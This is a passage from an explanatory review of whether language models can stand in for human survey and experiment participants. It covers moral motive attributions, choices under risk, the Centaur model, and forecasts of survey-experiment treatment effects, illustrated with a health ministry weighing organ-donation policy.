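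Based on these results, a health ministry that asked a simulated panel whether heavy drinkers should have lower priority for a transplant would probably be told that the public wants everyone to have an equal chance. It could then be unprepared for the reaction to an equal-chance policy, which most people think is too lenient. People might, however, choose differently with a real kidney. The ministry might do better to ask the model what percentage of people would choose each patient. Hosseini and colleagues did not test this, because they asked the models to answer as participants, but asking directly about the public did improve predictions of disagreement in Dillion and colleagues' work.

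### The same verdict with different motives

Even when a model and the public judge an act the same way, they may differ about why the person did it. Whistleblowing is a good test because people often approve of a whistleblower while suspecting a grudge.

In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) used a scenario that two groups of 125 and 742 people had already judged. Dr Bauer, a physician, learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments that never took place. Depending on the version, Dr Bauer tells nobody, the hospital's compliance department, an outside authority or a national newspaper. Participants rated Dr Bauer's moral character and four possible motives on six-point scales. Wu and Dreher had five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, give the same ratings as 200 personas for each version.

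The models broadly reproduced people's ranking of Dr Bauer's character across the four versions. In the smaller group's version of the story, the models' ratings had correlations of between 0.90 and 0.95 with people's average judgments. This is weak evidence because there are only four averages to compare. For example, Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.92 even though it rated silence and going to the press almost identically. The differences in ratings between reporting the fraud and staying silent are more informative.

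| Rating of Dr Bauer | Change among people when the fraud is reported | Change in the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Sense of duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wish to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Wish to harm the colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People thought better of Dr Bauer for reporting the fraud, but they also judged Dr Bauer more hostile towards the colleague and no more motivated to help others. All five models treated the report as a sign of wanting to help. Averaged over all the versions, the models rated hostility 1.07 points lower than people did.

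Participants who saw more hostility in Dr Bauer also judged the physician's character more harshly. This link was weaker in four of the five models than in people. Raising those models' hostility ratings to the human level would therefore not be enough to make their judgments of character as sensitive to hostility as people's.

Newer models show much the same pattern. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, gave the scenario to four Claude models from 2026, including Claude Fable 5.1. When Dr Bauer reported the fraud, all four rated the physician as more concerned for others, less self-interested and less hostile than people did. The size of the difference varied widely, ranging from 0.08 to 1.71 points for hostility.

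Rating scales can suggest motives that people might not have thought of themselves, so Wu and Shi also used an earlier study in which people answered in their own words. The 201 participants read about an insurance employee whose colleagues misled customers, then wrote why he reported them or kept quiet. Depending on the version of the story, 8.5% to 16.3% of their answers named a hostile motive, such as revenge or a wish to embarrass the colleagues. Google's Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small open-weight model, completed a sentence about the employee's reasons 100 times for each version, and 0% to 1% of its completions named a hostile motive. With about 50 people per version, the human percentages represent only four to eight answers each, but the difference appeared in all four versions.

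Wu and Shi then added a sentence to the story that gave the employee a grudge, and 55% to 93% of the model's completions included a hostile motive. An added sentence about moving an armchair left the figure at 0% to 7%. So the model can describe malice when the text supplies a reason for it, but people are more willing to suspect malice without one.

### Is the malice missing or held back?

The model may rate hostility low because it detects little of it in the story. Or it may detect as much as people do but give a politer answer, because its training discouraged accusing people of malice. The answers alone cannot show which explanation is right, so Wu and Shi examined Gemma's internal workings.

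A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and its next word depends on those numbers. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers, with the weights chosen so that the total tracks one property of the text. To build a probe for each motive, Wu and Shi described each of 70 everyday events in four versions that differed only in the sentence explaining why the person acted.

They applied the probes to the whistleblowing story at the exact point where Gemma was about to give its rating, and put the probe's reading and the rating on the same scale. A value of 1 is the level for texts that state the motive outright, and 0 is the level for texts that state an opposite motive. These are the results when Dr Bauer reports the fraud inside the clinic:

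| Motive | Probe reading | Gemma's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Wish to harm the colleague | 0.10 | −0.02 |

For the two selfish or hostile motives, the probe readings were as low as the ratings, apart from differences that could be chance. Wu and Shi found no suspicion in the model's internal state that was missing from its answers. For duty and concern for others, the ratings were much higher than the probe readings, so the extra virtue first appeared when the model answered.

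Wu and Shi checked whether the reading was low only because the probe could not detect hostility in this story. When they added a sentence saying that Dr Bauer wanted to harm the colleague, the reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. They then altered Gemma's internal numbers in the direction associated with hostility. This raised the ratings of hostility and self-interest to about the human level, but it also raised the rating of concern for others, which was already too high. No single adjustment reproduced the human pattern.

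The probe detects only information that a weighted sum can pick out, so Gemma may encode hostility in a form it misses. Wu and Shi also probed only one model, with 12 billion parameters, and nobody outside Anthropic can run the same test on Claude. If the result holds more widely, it limits how far forecasters can correct a model's answers. Wu and Shi argue that adjusting the output could remove the surplus virtue but could not add suspicion that the model doesn't encode.

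### Predicting blame and outrage

A model that misses someone's motive may still forecast average approval almost as well. In the whistleblowing studies, most people approved of reporting the fraud, and the models' answers also favored it. Blame depends more on motive, because people judge someone more harshly for the same act if they think it was done out of spite or greed.

Suppose a surgeon tells a newspaper that hospital managers have pressed grieving families to agree to organ donation. The ministry simulates the public's reaction, and the simulation predicts that most people will admire the surgeon. That may be correct. But if one person in ten suspects that the surgeon is acting on a grudge, those people may be the ones who write angry comments, and others may read the comments and begin to wonder. The simulation will miss this effect if almost none of its simulated people have the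 suspicion.

The ministry also has reason to worry about how people will see its motives. It may present deemed consent as a way to save lives, while part of the public suspects that it wants to save money or please the hospitals. If models rate governments' motives as generously as they rate whistleblowers', they will underestimate the public's anger. This is a guess, because both studies are about people who report wrongdoing at work, and neither measured outrage. Gemma's ratings in Wu and Shi's study weren't always generous, either. When Dr Bauer stayed silent, they were lower than people's, even for duty and concern for others.

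Following the grudge experiment, the ministry might partly fix this problem by rerunning the simulation with likely suspicions written into the story, for example that a minister's brother owns a transplant clinic, and seeing how much the predicted reaction changes. Wu and Shi had no human answers to the version with the grudge, so we don't know whether 55% to 93% is too many. The ministry would also have to know which suspicions to include, and the surest way to find out is to ask real people what they think is going on.

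## Can models predict what people choose under risk?

Predictions of how people choose between gambles are easier to check than predictions of their moral judgments. A gamble is a few amounts of money and the chance of getting each, so researchers can write thousands of them, offer each one to dozens of people and count how many accept. They have also held open competitions to predict those counts. Researchers therefore had a good idea of how accurate predictions could be before anyone tried a language model.

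### A sure 3,000 or an 80% chance of 4,000

Suppose someone can have 3,000 for certain, or take an 80% chance of 4,000 and a 20% chance of nothing. An option's expected value is the sum of its possible amounts, each multiplied by its probability. The gamble's expected value is 0.8 × 4,000 = 3,200, so a person who maximised expected value would gamble. When the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered people this choice in the 1970s, most took the 3,000.

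Their prospect theory gets this right by making two adjustments. It replaces an amount of money $x$ with a value $x^{0.88}$, because each extra unit of money matters a little less than the one before. It also replaces a probability $p$ with a decision weight:

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{0.61}}{\left(p^{0.61} + (1-p)^{0.61}\right)^{1/0.61}}$$

For $p = 0.8$ the weight is about 0.61, which matches the weighting function's exponent only by coincidence. The sure sum is then worth $3{,}000^{0.88}$, or about 1,148, and the gamble is worth $0.61 \times 4{,}000^{0.88}$, or about 898. The sure sum is worth more mainly because of the weight. With the true probability of 0.8, the gamble would be worth 1,183 and would still be the better option.

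Dividing both chances by four gives a choice between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, and most people now choose the 4,000. Prospect theory also predicts this, giving the options values of about 334 and 386, respectively. Someone who multiplied each probability by a fixed value for each sum could not make both choices, because dividing both products by four doesn't change which is larger. This is a version of the Allais paradox, named after the economist Maurice Allais.

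### Competitions to predict the choice

The calculation above gives the same answer for everybody, but a forecaster wants to know what share of people will gamble. In 2015 Ido Erev and colleagues ran a competition to predict such shares on problems covering 14 well-known biases. In *Behavior-Based Machine-Learning* (2016), Noti, Levi and colleagues built a machine-learning program around psychological features, and it did better than the competition's other learning-based models.

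*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes a larger competition that followed in 2018. Entrants could train their models on people's choices in 210 problems. They then had to predict the choices in 60 more, which the organisers kept secret until after the deadline. Entrants submitted twenty models in time.

The organisers scored each model by its equivalent number of observations, a measure much like the one Bang and colleagues use for polls. The winner, which combined machine learning with behavioural theory, scored 23.7. This means a researcher would have to watch about 24 people choose before their average predicted the next person's choice better than the model did. The best entry without machine learning scored 22.7, and the only entry without any behavioural theory scored 15.2 and came 16th.

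The combination clearly beats machine learning without theory, but its lead over theory alone could easily be chance. People often conclude from these results that it beats both.

Both of those entries drew heavily on a model called BEAST, short for "best estimate and sampling tools". According to *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026), BEAST values an option by adding together its expected value, the average of a few outcomes that the person brings to mind, and random noise. People bring outcomes to mind in four ways, which correspond to tendencies to avoid immediate regret, avoid the worst outcome, maximise the chance of gaining anything, and treat all outcomes as equally likely.

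In the example, the gamble has the higher expected value and would leave a person with less regret four times out of five. But the sure sum has the better worst outcome (3,000 against 0) and the better chance of a gain (100% against 80%). The sure sum is also the better choice if the gamble's two outcomes seem equally likely, since 4,000 and 0 average 2,000.

Plonsky and colleagues compared BEAST with older theories on 48 of the unseen problems, using only the choices people made before they saw any results. The RMSE of the predicted shares was 10 percentage points for BEAST, 14 for a version of prospect theory that allows random variation between choices, and 37 for a version in which everybody chooses the same option. Most of the gap between the last two comes from ignoring disagreement, which is also a common fault of simulated respondents.

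### More data, and unknown odds

Theory helped so much in 2018 partly because there were only 210 problems to learn from. Joshua Peterson and colleagues later published choices13k, a dataset of about 13,000 problems. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reports that a neural network trained on choices13k found regularities that none of the 21 existing theories captured. The network also learned the curved value function of prospect theory without having it built in.

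A short formula can now do as well. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) describes an automated search for formulas that balance accuracy against complexity. One formula predicted which option people preferred with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 82.33% for a neural version of prospect theory by Peterson and colleagues. Any language model should have to beat baselines like these, which take almost no compute to run. Choices13k is also one of the 20 datasets in *SimBench* (2025), a broader benchmark by Hu, Baumann and colleagues on which the best model scored 40.8 out of 100.

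These figures are for problems in which people know the odds, which economists call decisions under risk, as opposed to ambiguity, where the odds are unknown. Prospect theory needs a probability to convert into a weight, so it can't make a calculation for an ambiguous option as it stands. People also often avoid an option simply because its odds are unknown. The 2018 competition's overall scores combine both kinds of problem, with 40 of the 270 being ambiguous.

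There is therefore much less evidence on ambiguity, although ambiguity is more common outside the laboratory. Someone deciding whether to join an organ-donor register, for example, isn't given the probabilities of the possible outcomes.

### Language models expect too much rationality

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested five language models on 9,831 choices13k problems with known odds. They asked the models to predict one participant's choice, to predict the share of participants choosing each option, and to choose as a participant would. All three requests produced similar results.

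When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated 0.94 with the option that has the higher expected value. People's choices correlated only 0.48 with that option and 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions.

Step-by-step reasoning did not help much. It raised GPT-4-Turbo's correlation with human choices from 0.60 to 0.64, but it also raised the RMSE from 37 to 40 percentage points. The error rose partly because a model that has worked out the "right" answer gives it every time, so the forecast becomes 0% or 100%. BEAST was tested on different problems, so the comparison is rough, but its error was far smaller, at 10 points.

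Liu and colleagues suggest that the training text may be partly responsible, because editors remove mistakes from books and articles. They also asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices, and those predictions were closer to what people did.

Newer models calculate even more reliably. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) recorded how often models took a gamble instead of a sure option:

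| Model | Gamble has higher expected value | Gamble has lower expected value | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 3% | 28% |
| Grok 4.3 | 97% | 9% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 6% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 11% | 32% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 54% | 57% |

Every model except GPT-4o-mini showed some human-like caution, leaning towards the sure option when the expected values were equal. But if GPT-5.2 treated the choice between a sure 3,000 and a possible 4,000 like the gambles in this study, it would nearly always take the gamble, which most people refuse.

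The models were making their own choices, and they might answer differently if asked to predict people's choices. No one seems to have published a repeat of Liu and colleagues' prediction test with the models of late 2026, which is surprising because it would cost little to run.

Other studies from 2026 mostly report similar results. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds that reasoning models maximise expected gains unless the prompt tells them otherwise. One model, asked to show fear, identified the gamble as having the higher expected value but avoided it because the user wanted fear. Simulating a nervous person this way may shift the model's choices in the right direction, but someone still has to know how nervous real people are.

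*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fitted a version of prospect theory with four adjustable numbers to the choices of both models and people. The fitted theory reproduced reasoning models' choices almost perfectly, and its correlation with people's choices was above 0.75. The choices of ordinary conversational models varied considerably when the odds were implicit.

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports results that seem to point the other way. On questions about preferences, answers became more human-like as models became larger or more advanced, while on questions about beliefs, the advanced models were often rational. However, the large advanced models tested (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B) all date from 2024 or earlier. At least one question also comes from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper, so the models may have recognised a famous example.

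### Consistent in the wrong places

Models can be more orderly than people in ways other than maximising expected value. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1-mini to build digital twins from its public dataset of 2,058 Americans, and gave people and twins the same classic experiments.

In the Allais problem, every twin chose the safer option in both versions, whereas people split between the options and chose differently in the two versions. In the standard form of the problem, the riskier option has the higher expected value, so the twins were consistent but did not maximise expected value. In a guessing task, all the twins used the best strategy, compared with about 30% of people. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) likewise includes "hyper-rationality" among five distortions it finds in twins.

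The twins did reproduce some biases. Like people, they took more risks when a problem described the options as losses instead of gains. But when a problem involved money already spent, they showed the opposite of the human effect. Toubia and colleagues found no simple rule for which biases would appear.

A model can also match people's choices without weighing the factors as they do. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, studied this in shopping, where buyers weigh price against quality. They asked 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to choose between a standard and a premium product, presenting the purchase as either a treat or a routine replacement. Every model chose the premium product more often when the purchase was presented as a treat, as people do.

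Sun and colleagues were testing the theory that this happens because people buying a treat care less about price and more about quality. They could check this in ten of the models by slightly varying prices and descriptions. Only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt showed both less concern for price and more for quality. If the theory is right about people, a shop could trust a model that doesn't show both changes to predict that a gift display will shift buyers toward pricier jam, but not to predict how many sales it would lose by raising prices.

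Training models to be assistants may be part of the problem. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used a large new collection of psychology experiments to compare models before and after this training. The training consistently made the models match human behaviour less well. The gap was wider in newer generations, even though the versions without this training kept getting better at matching people.

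### Training on ten million choices

One remedy is to train a model on what people actually chose. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built *Centaur* this way, using plain-text records of 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The experiments include gambles, memory tests and "bandit" tasks, in which people learn by trial and error which of several slot machines pays best. The team trained the model to predict each choice from the instructions and everything that had happened to that person so far in the experiment. They left the original Llama model's parameters unchanged and trained a set of added parameters equal to 0.15% of its size.

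Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. They also tested it on altered tasks. One replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, and another added a third slot machine to a task that had two. The model was also tested on logic questions based on a law-school admission test, although its training data contained no logical reasoning.

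Their measure of error is the negative log-likelihood, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the choice a person really made. An error of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-0.44}$, or 64%. Converted in this way, the results were:

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
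| New story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Third slot machine | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic questions | 19% | 15% | none available |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments where Binz and colleagues could compare them. Its result for logic is less impressive than the improvement over Llama suggests. Questions on that admission test normally have five possible answers, and if the experiment kept all five, guessing evenly would have given each a 20% probability.

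### What the critics found

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur relied on patterns in the sequence of answers, such as a habit of repeating the last choice. They removed the instructions from four tasks, or replaced them with an instruction to always answer "J". Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models. Even when Liu and Ding deleted everything except the earlier choices, Centaur outperformed those models on two of the four tasks. Each change made its predictions worse, though, so it was using some of the deleted text.

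Oh and Gobet tested the same suspicion across 27 experiments, using smaller models that they trained on Centaur's data. Removing the instructions made the predictions only slightly worse. Replacing the details of what people saw and won with vague phrases such as "some points" made them worse than chance, and accounted for 76% of the total decline. So in most experiments these models do use the content of the task, and the four tasks that Liu and Ding chose were probably unusual.

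On familiar experiments, all fourteen of Oh and Gobet's fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning, but only three did on 18 experiments from outside the training data. Larger models did better on these 18, so Centaur might too, but most of what the smaller models learned seems specific to particular kinds of experiment. Centaur's failure on Schröder and colleagues' reworded moral scenarios fits this pattern.

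*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) raises a more serious problem for replacing human participants with simulated ones. In Centaur's main tests, the model sees a real person's earlier choices and predicts only the next one. When it simulates a participant, there are no real choices to use, so it must continue from choices it generated itself.

A task with two slot machines shows the difference. One machine pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these rates swap after 50 rounds. Because people rarely switch machines, a rule that repeats the person's last choice predicts most of their choices correctly. If the rule had to generate every choice itself, it would stay with the first machine and might never switch after the rates swapped.

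Centaur had some of this weakness. It predicted the next choice better than Llama did, but when it ran alone it adapted less well to the swap, and in some runs it never adapted. The comparison data for this task came from a standard learning model, not from people. Namazova and colleagues used human data for a second task, in which people explore more when they have more rounds left. Centaur did not show that effect.

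Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur's exploration in this second task was human-like. They measured the overall level of reward and exploration, while the other team measured how choices changed from round to round, so a simulation could match people on the first measure but not the second.

In a card-sorting test that was not in Centaur's training data, a specialised model outperformed Centaur both at predicting a person's next choice and at generating choices on its own. Other critiques, including *Not Even Wrong* (2025), object that Centaur proposes no mechanism of thought. That is a fair objection to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but it has little bearing on whether its predictions are right.

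Centaur predicts a person's choices well when it has fifty of their earlier choices in a familiar kind of task. A health ministry trying to predict how people will respond to a new risk has no such record to provide.

### Judging someone else's gamble

Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed in 1988 that people rate the same risky decision as worse when it turns out badly, even though the person who made it could not have known the result. Psychologists call this outcome bias. It matters for predicting public reactions because the public often hears about a decision only after it has gone wrong. If the ministry allowed surgeons to use kidneys from older donors and a patient died, many people might condemn the policy even though it had given that patient the best available odds.

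Models do well at the related task of inferring what someone likes from what they chose. Liu and colleagues compared GPT-4o's inferences with people's in 47 cases and found a correlation of 0.97. People interpret others' choices by assuming they are rational, so a model that also treats choices as rational gives the same answers. In outcome bias, however, the observers themselves judge irrationally, and a model that treats people as rational could easily miss it.

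Toubia and colleagues came closest to a direct test in one of the experiments they gave to people and their twins. Participants read about a physician's decision to operate on a patient and rated it on a seven-point scale. People rated the decision more favourably when the operation succeeded than when it failed, even though the successful operation was the riskier one in the story. The twins all rated the decision as correct or clearly correct, and the outcome made no significant difference to their ratings.

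This is weak evidence that models lack outcome bias, because it comes from a single story and a small model from 2025. The twins may also approve of almost anything a physician recommends, which would leave their ratings little room to fall when an operation fails. That would fit the results of another experiment, in which about 45% of people refused a vaccine that carried a 5% chance of death but prevented a flu with a 10% chance of death, compared with 4% of the twins.

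No one has yet run a good test of whether current models reproduce outcome bias. A researcher could run one cheaply by describing the same decision with the same odds and changing only the result. The test could cover decisions by investors, engineers and ministers as well as physicians. Until someone runs it, the ministry should not treat a calm simulated reaction to a patient's death as a sign that the real reaction will be calm.

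## Can models predict how an experiment will change people's answers?

A test of outcome bias is a small survey experiment. Social scientists run many such experiments to find out whether a message or a change of wording alters people's answers. A model that could predict these effects would be useful even if it were poor at estimating the opinions themselves.

### Running both halves of an experiment on a model

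Suppose the health ministry wants to know whether reading about a patient who is waiting for a kidney makes people more likely to support deemed consent. With real people, it would randomly assign 2,000 adults to two groups, show the story to one group, and ask everyone the same question. The simulated version uses the same materials:

1. Write personas that match the people who would take part.
2. Give the model each persona, the story and the question, and record its answer.
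3. Do the same without the story.
4. Average the answers in each condition, then subtract one average from the other.

In symbols, the predicted effect is

$$\hat\tau = \bar y_{\text{story}} - \bar y_{\text{no story}}.$$

If 62% of the personas support the rule after the story and 54% without it, the predicted effect is 8 points. If the real figures are 51% and 47%, the actual effect is 4 points, so the model predicted the right direction but twice the real size. Each persona can take part in both conditions because the model starts afresh with every prompt, whereas a real person who has read the story can no longer answer as someone who hasn't.

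The effect measured in an experiment is only an estimate. With 1,000 people in each group and opinion split about evenly, its standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 2.2 percentage points. Even a perfect forecast of the true effect would therefore seem to be off by about that much.

With real people, random assignment ensures that the groups differ only by chance before one of them reads the story, so researchers can attribute any difference in answers beyond chance to the story. *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, a paper from the music-streaming company Spotify, points out that researchers lose this guarantee when they replace people's responses with predictions. (An A/B test is a company's randomised comparison of two versions of a product.) The simulation measures the story's effect on the model. To treat that as the effect on people, researchers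 have to assume that the model's answers capture every way the story affects people's answers. This assumption could fail if, for example, the story works by reminding readers of a sick relative, because few personas mention any relatives.

Although no one can check this assumption for an experiment that hasn't been run, researchers can measure how well the procedure would have predicted many past experiments.

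### Seventy American experiments

The most important check is a July 2026 *Nature* study by Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 469 treatment effects and 119,330 participants. All the experiments were preregistered, meaning the researchers filed their plans before seeing the results. GPT-4 answered as a representative sample of Americans in each condition, and the team subtracted one condition's answers from another's to get the predicted effects.

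The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects. The team's 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 for an earlier version of the collection, which had 476 effects and 105,165 participants. This means that a straight line fitted to the predictions would account for about 72% of the variation in the real effects (0.85 squared), not that 85% of the predictions were right.

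GPT-4's success does not seem to come from recalling published results. Many of the studies came out after its training cutoff, and the correlation stayed high for those not published or posted online by then. It also stayed high for prominent open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep. This is useful because, as Bickley notes, companies can change or withdraw their own models without notice, which prevents other researchers from repeating the work.

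The team also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies with 606 effects. A megastudy tests many interventions at once, usually on the same outcome, so it is closer to the ministry's problem of choosing between letters. The correlations were lower for the megastudies, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

One likely reason is that competing interventions tend to have similar effects, which are hard to tell apart from chance. If $V$ is the variance of the true effects and $E$ is the variance that sampling error adds, the highest correlation that any forecaster can expect is

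$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{V}{V+E}}.$$

Suppose each letter's effect is measured with a standard error of 1 point. If the true effects of twenty letters typically differ from their average by 4 points, a perfect forecaster's predictions would have a correlation of about 0.97 with the measured effects. If the true effects differ by only 1 point, the correlation would be 0.71. A lower correlation in a megastudy therefore means that the model's ranking of the interventions is less useful, though its predictions of their effects may be just as accurate.

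### What inflated effects do to a decision

GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. This error may not change which letter looks best, but it matters for any decision that depends on the size of the effects.

Say the ministry wants to win 40,000 more supporters with a leaflet that costs €1 a copy. At the predicted 8 points, it needs 500,000 leaflets, or €12.50 for each new supporter. At the real 4 points, it needs a million leaflets, or €25 for each new supporter.

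Researchers who use a simulation to plan a real experiment would make a larger mistake. When opinion on a yes-or-no question is evenly split, an experiment needs, by a standard rule, about $4/\delta^2$ people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size $\delta$. An effect of 8 points needs 625 people per group, and an effect of 4 points needs 2,500. If the simulation predicted 8 points and the real effect was 4, a team that recruited 625 people per group would have only about a 29% chance of detecting it, and might well conclude that the story has no effect.

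The ranking is reliable only if the model exaggerates every effect by roughly the same factor. Suppose a moving letter really adds 2 points and a factual one adds 4, but the model triples the effect of the moving letter and predicts the factual one correctly. It then predicts 6 points for the moving letter and 4 for the factual one, so the ministry sends the less effective letter.

A model that ranks messages accurately by their effect can also help someone do harm, even if it predicts effects twice as large as the real ones. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. As Bickley explains, a model might refuse to write anti-vaccine messages and still help someone pick the most damaging ones from an existing set.

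### How well people forecast experiments

A correlation of 0.85 is less impressive if the experiments were easy to predict. Some results are obvious in advance, and researchers design many interventions because they expect them to work.

Economists studied how well people forecast experiments before language models could make such forecasts. Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked academic experts to predict how 15 incentives and messages would change people's effort at a simple task. The experts' average forecast was close to the results, and closer than 96% of the individual forecasts. Experts predicted the sizes of the effects better than non-experts, but were no better at ranking the treatments.

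The average of a group's forecasts sets a much higher standard than a typical expert does, because individual mistakes partly cancel out. GPT-4 met this standard in the *Nature* study, where it was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) found much the same in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, which used a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The average forecasts of 119 experts correlated at 0.87 with the actual effects, compared with 0.89 for GPT-4 and only 0.07 for GPT-3.5. These effects all come from one research project, so the 0.02 difference between GPT-4 and the experts isn't meaningful, but the gap between the two models is very large.

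Matching the experts does not make them redundant. The *Nature* study found that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. To see why, suppose that two forecasts have the same mean squared error $\sigma^2$, are right on average, and make errors that correlate at $\rho$. The mean squared error of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2(1+\rho)}{2}.$$

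If the model and the experts always made the same mistakes, $\rho$ would be 1 and averaging their predictions would not reduce the error. At $\rho = 0.5$, averaging removes a quarter of the squared error. The gain in the *Nature* study therefore suggests that GPT-4 and people tend to mispredict different effects.

People can also consult a model while making their own forecasts. In a second study, Lippert and colleagues let people from a university's volunteer pool use a GPT-4 chatbot, and the volunteers' forecasts became significantly more accurate. This may be the most practical result for a ministry with no behavioural scientists.

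### Effects that aren't there, and effects that depend on the reader

Correlations across hundreds of effects are weak evidence of whether a model can recognise an intervention that does nothing. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024) tested this more directly by running 154 published experiments from psychology and management on GPT-4. GPT-4 produced a statistically significant effect in 71.6% of the cases where the original study had found no effect.

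Some of those effects may be real, because a small study can easily miss a small effect, but it is hard to believe that most of them are. Halving the predictions would roughly correct the average exaggeration in the *Nature* study, but it would not eliminate false effects. If a letter that has no effect is predicted to have an effect of 6 points, halving the prediction still leaves 3. Testing for statistical significance doesn't solve the problem either, because a researcher can add simulated participants until almost any difference becomes significant.

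GPT-4 did better on main effects, the overall differences between conditions. For 76% of the 618 main effects, it produced a significant result in the same direction as the original. But its estimates were mostly too large, and only 19% of its 95% confidence intervals contained the original effect size. Many of the original effect sizes were probably too large themselves, because journals prefer striking results, so GPT-4 may exaggerate the true effects even more.

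Interactions, which are effects that depend on something else, were harder to predict. For example, the kidney story might persuade younger people but not older people. GPT-4 reproduced 47% of the 138 interactions. The original studies may explain part of the shortfall. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so in an experiment with four equal groups, its standard error is twice that of a main effect. Published interactions are therefore probably flukes more often than published main effects are.

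In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) examined both kinds of effect in one experiment with 522 people. Participants rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. For 244 participants, each headline carried a label ranging from "Inaccurate" to "Accurate", supposedly an AI system's verdict. The other 278 saw no labels. Three models then gave a rating for every combination of participant and headline, using a persona that included the participant's politics.

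| Result | People | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in ratings due to the labels | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 16.8% |
| Variation due to labels working differently by political group | 0.2% | almost none | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| How much higher people rate their own side's headlines than the other side's, in points | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Correlation with the changes in people's ratings | – | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.72 |

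The labels raised ratings overall in all three models, as they did among people. But they explained more than fifty times as much of the variation in Llama's ratings as in people's. If Llama's ratings also varied less than people's, this comparison somewhat exaggerates its sensitivity to the labels, because a shift of the same size would make up a larger share of the total variation.

Gemma's predictions correlated with the changes in people's ratings almost as strongly as GPT-5.2's did, but Gemma understated the labels' overall effect and greatly overstated how much that effect depended on politics. Someone comparing the two models by correlation alone would have seen little difference. The correlations are also less impressive than they look, because it is easy to guess that "Accurate" raises a rating more than "Inaccurate" does.

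GPT-5.2 came close to the human results on nearly every measure. The other two models are far less capable and small enough to run on an ordinary computer, so the study is good evidence against using small models but rather weak evidence against using the best ones. Even GPT-5.2 missed the modest difference between political groups in how they responded to the labels. A campaign would need to predict such differences to know whom a message would persuade.

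### Training on past experiments

If models exaggerate effects, training them on the results of real experiments, where most effects are small, might correct this. For *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues built the largest dataset for this purpose, SocSci210, which holds 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments with public data. They fine-tuned models on the individual responses and then tested them on studies left out of the training.

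In the paper's 2025 conference version, the best model, Socrates-Qwen-14B, matched the distributions of human answers in these unseen studies 36% better. That figure supersedes the 26% gain reported in an earlier version, which some later work still quotes.

This result is more encouraging than Oh and Gobet's. They tested models trained on Centaur's data, and most did no better on unfamiliar experiments than the best model without fine-tuning. Survey experiments resemble each other more than laboratory tasks do, which may explain the difference.

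But both figures describe how closely the simulated answers match the human ones within each condition, not how well the model predicts treatment effects. The ministry's simulation, for example, predicted 62% support with the story and 54% without it, when the real figures were 51% and 47%. If fine-tuning lowered the predictions to 53% and 45%, both would be within two points of the real figures, but the predicted effect would still be 8 points instead of 4. To find out whether training on past experiments corrects this exaggeration, researchers also have to compare the predicted and real differences between conditions.

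### Asking for the effect directly

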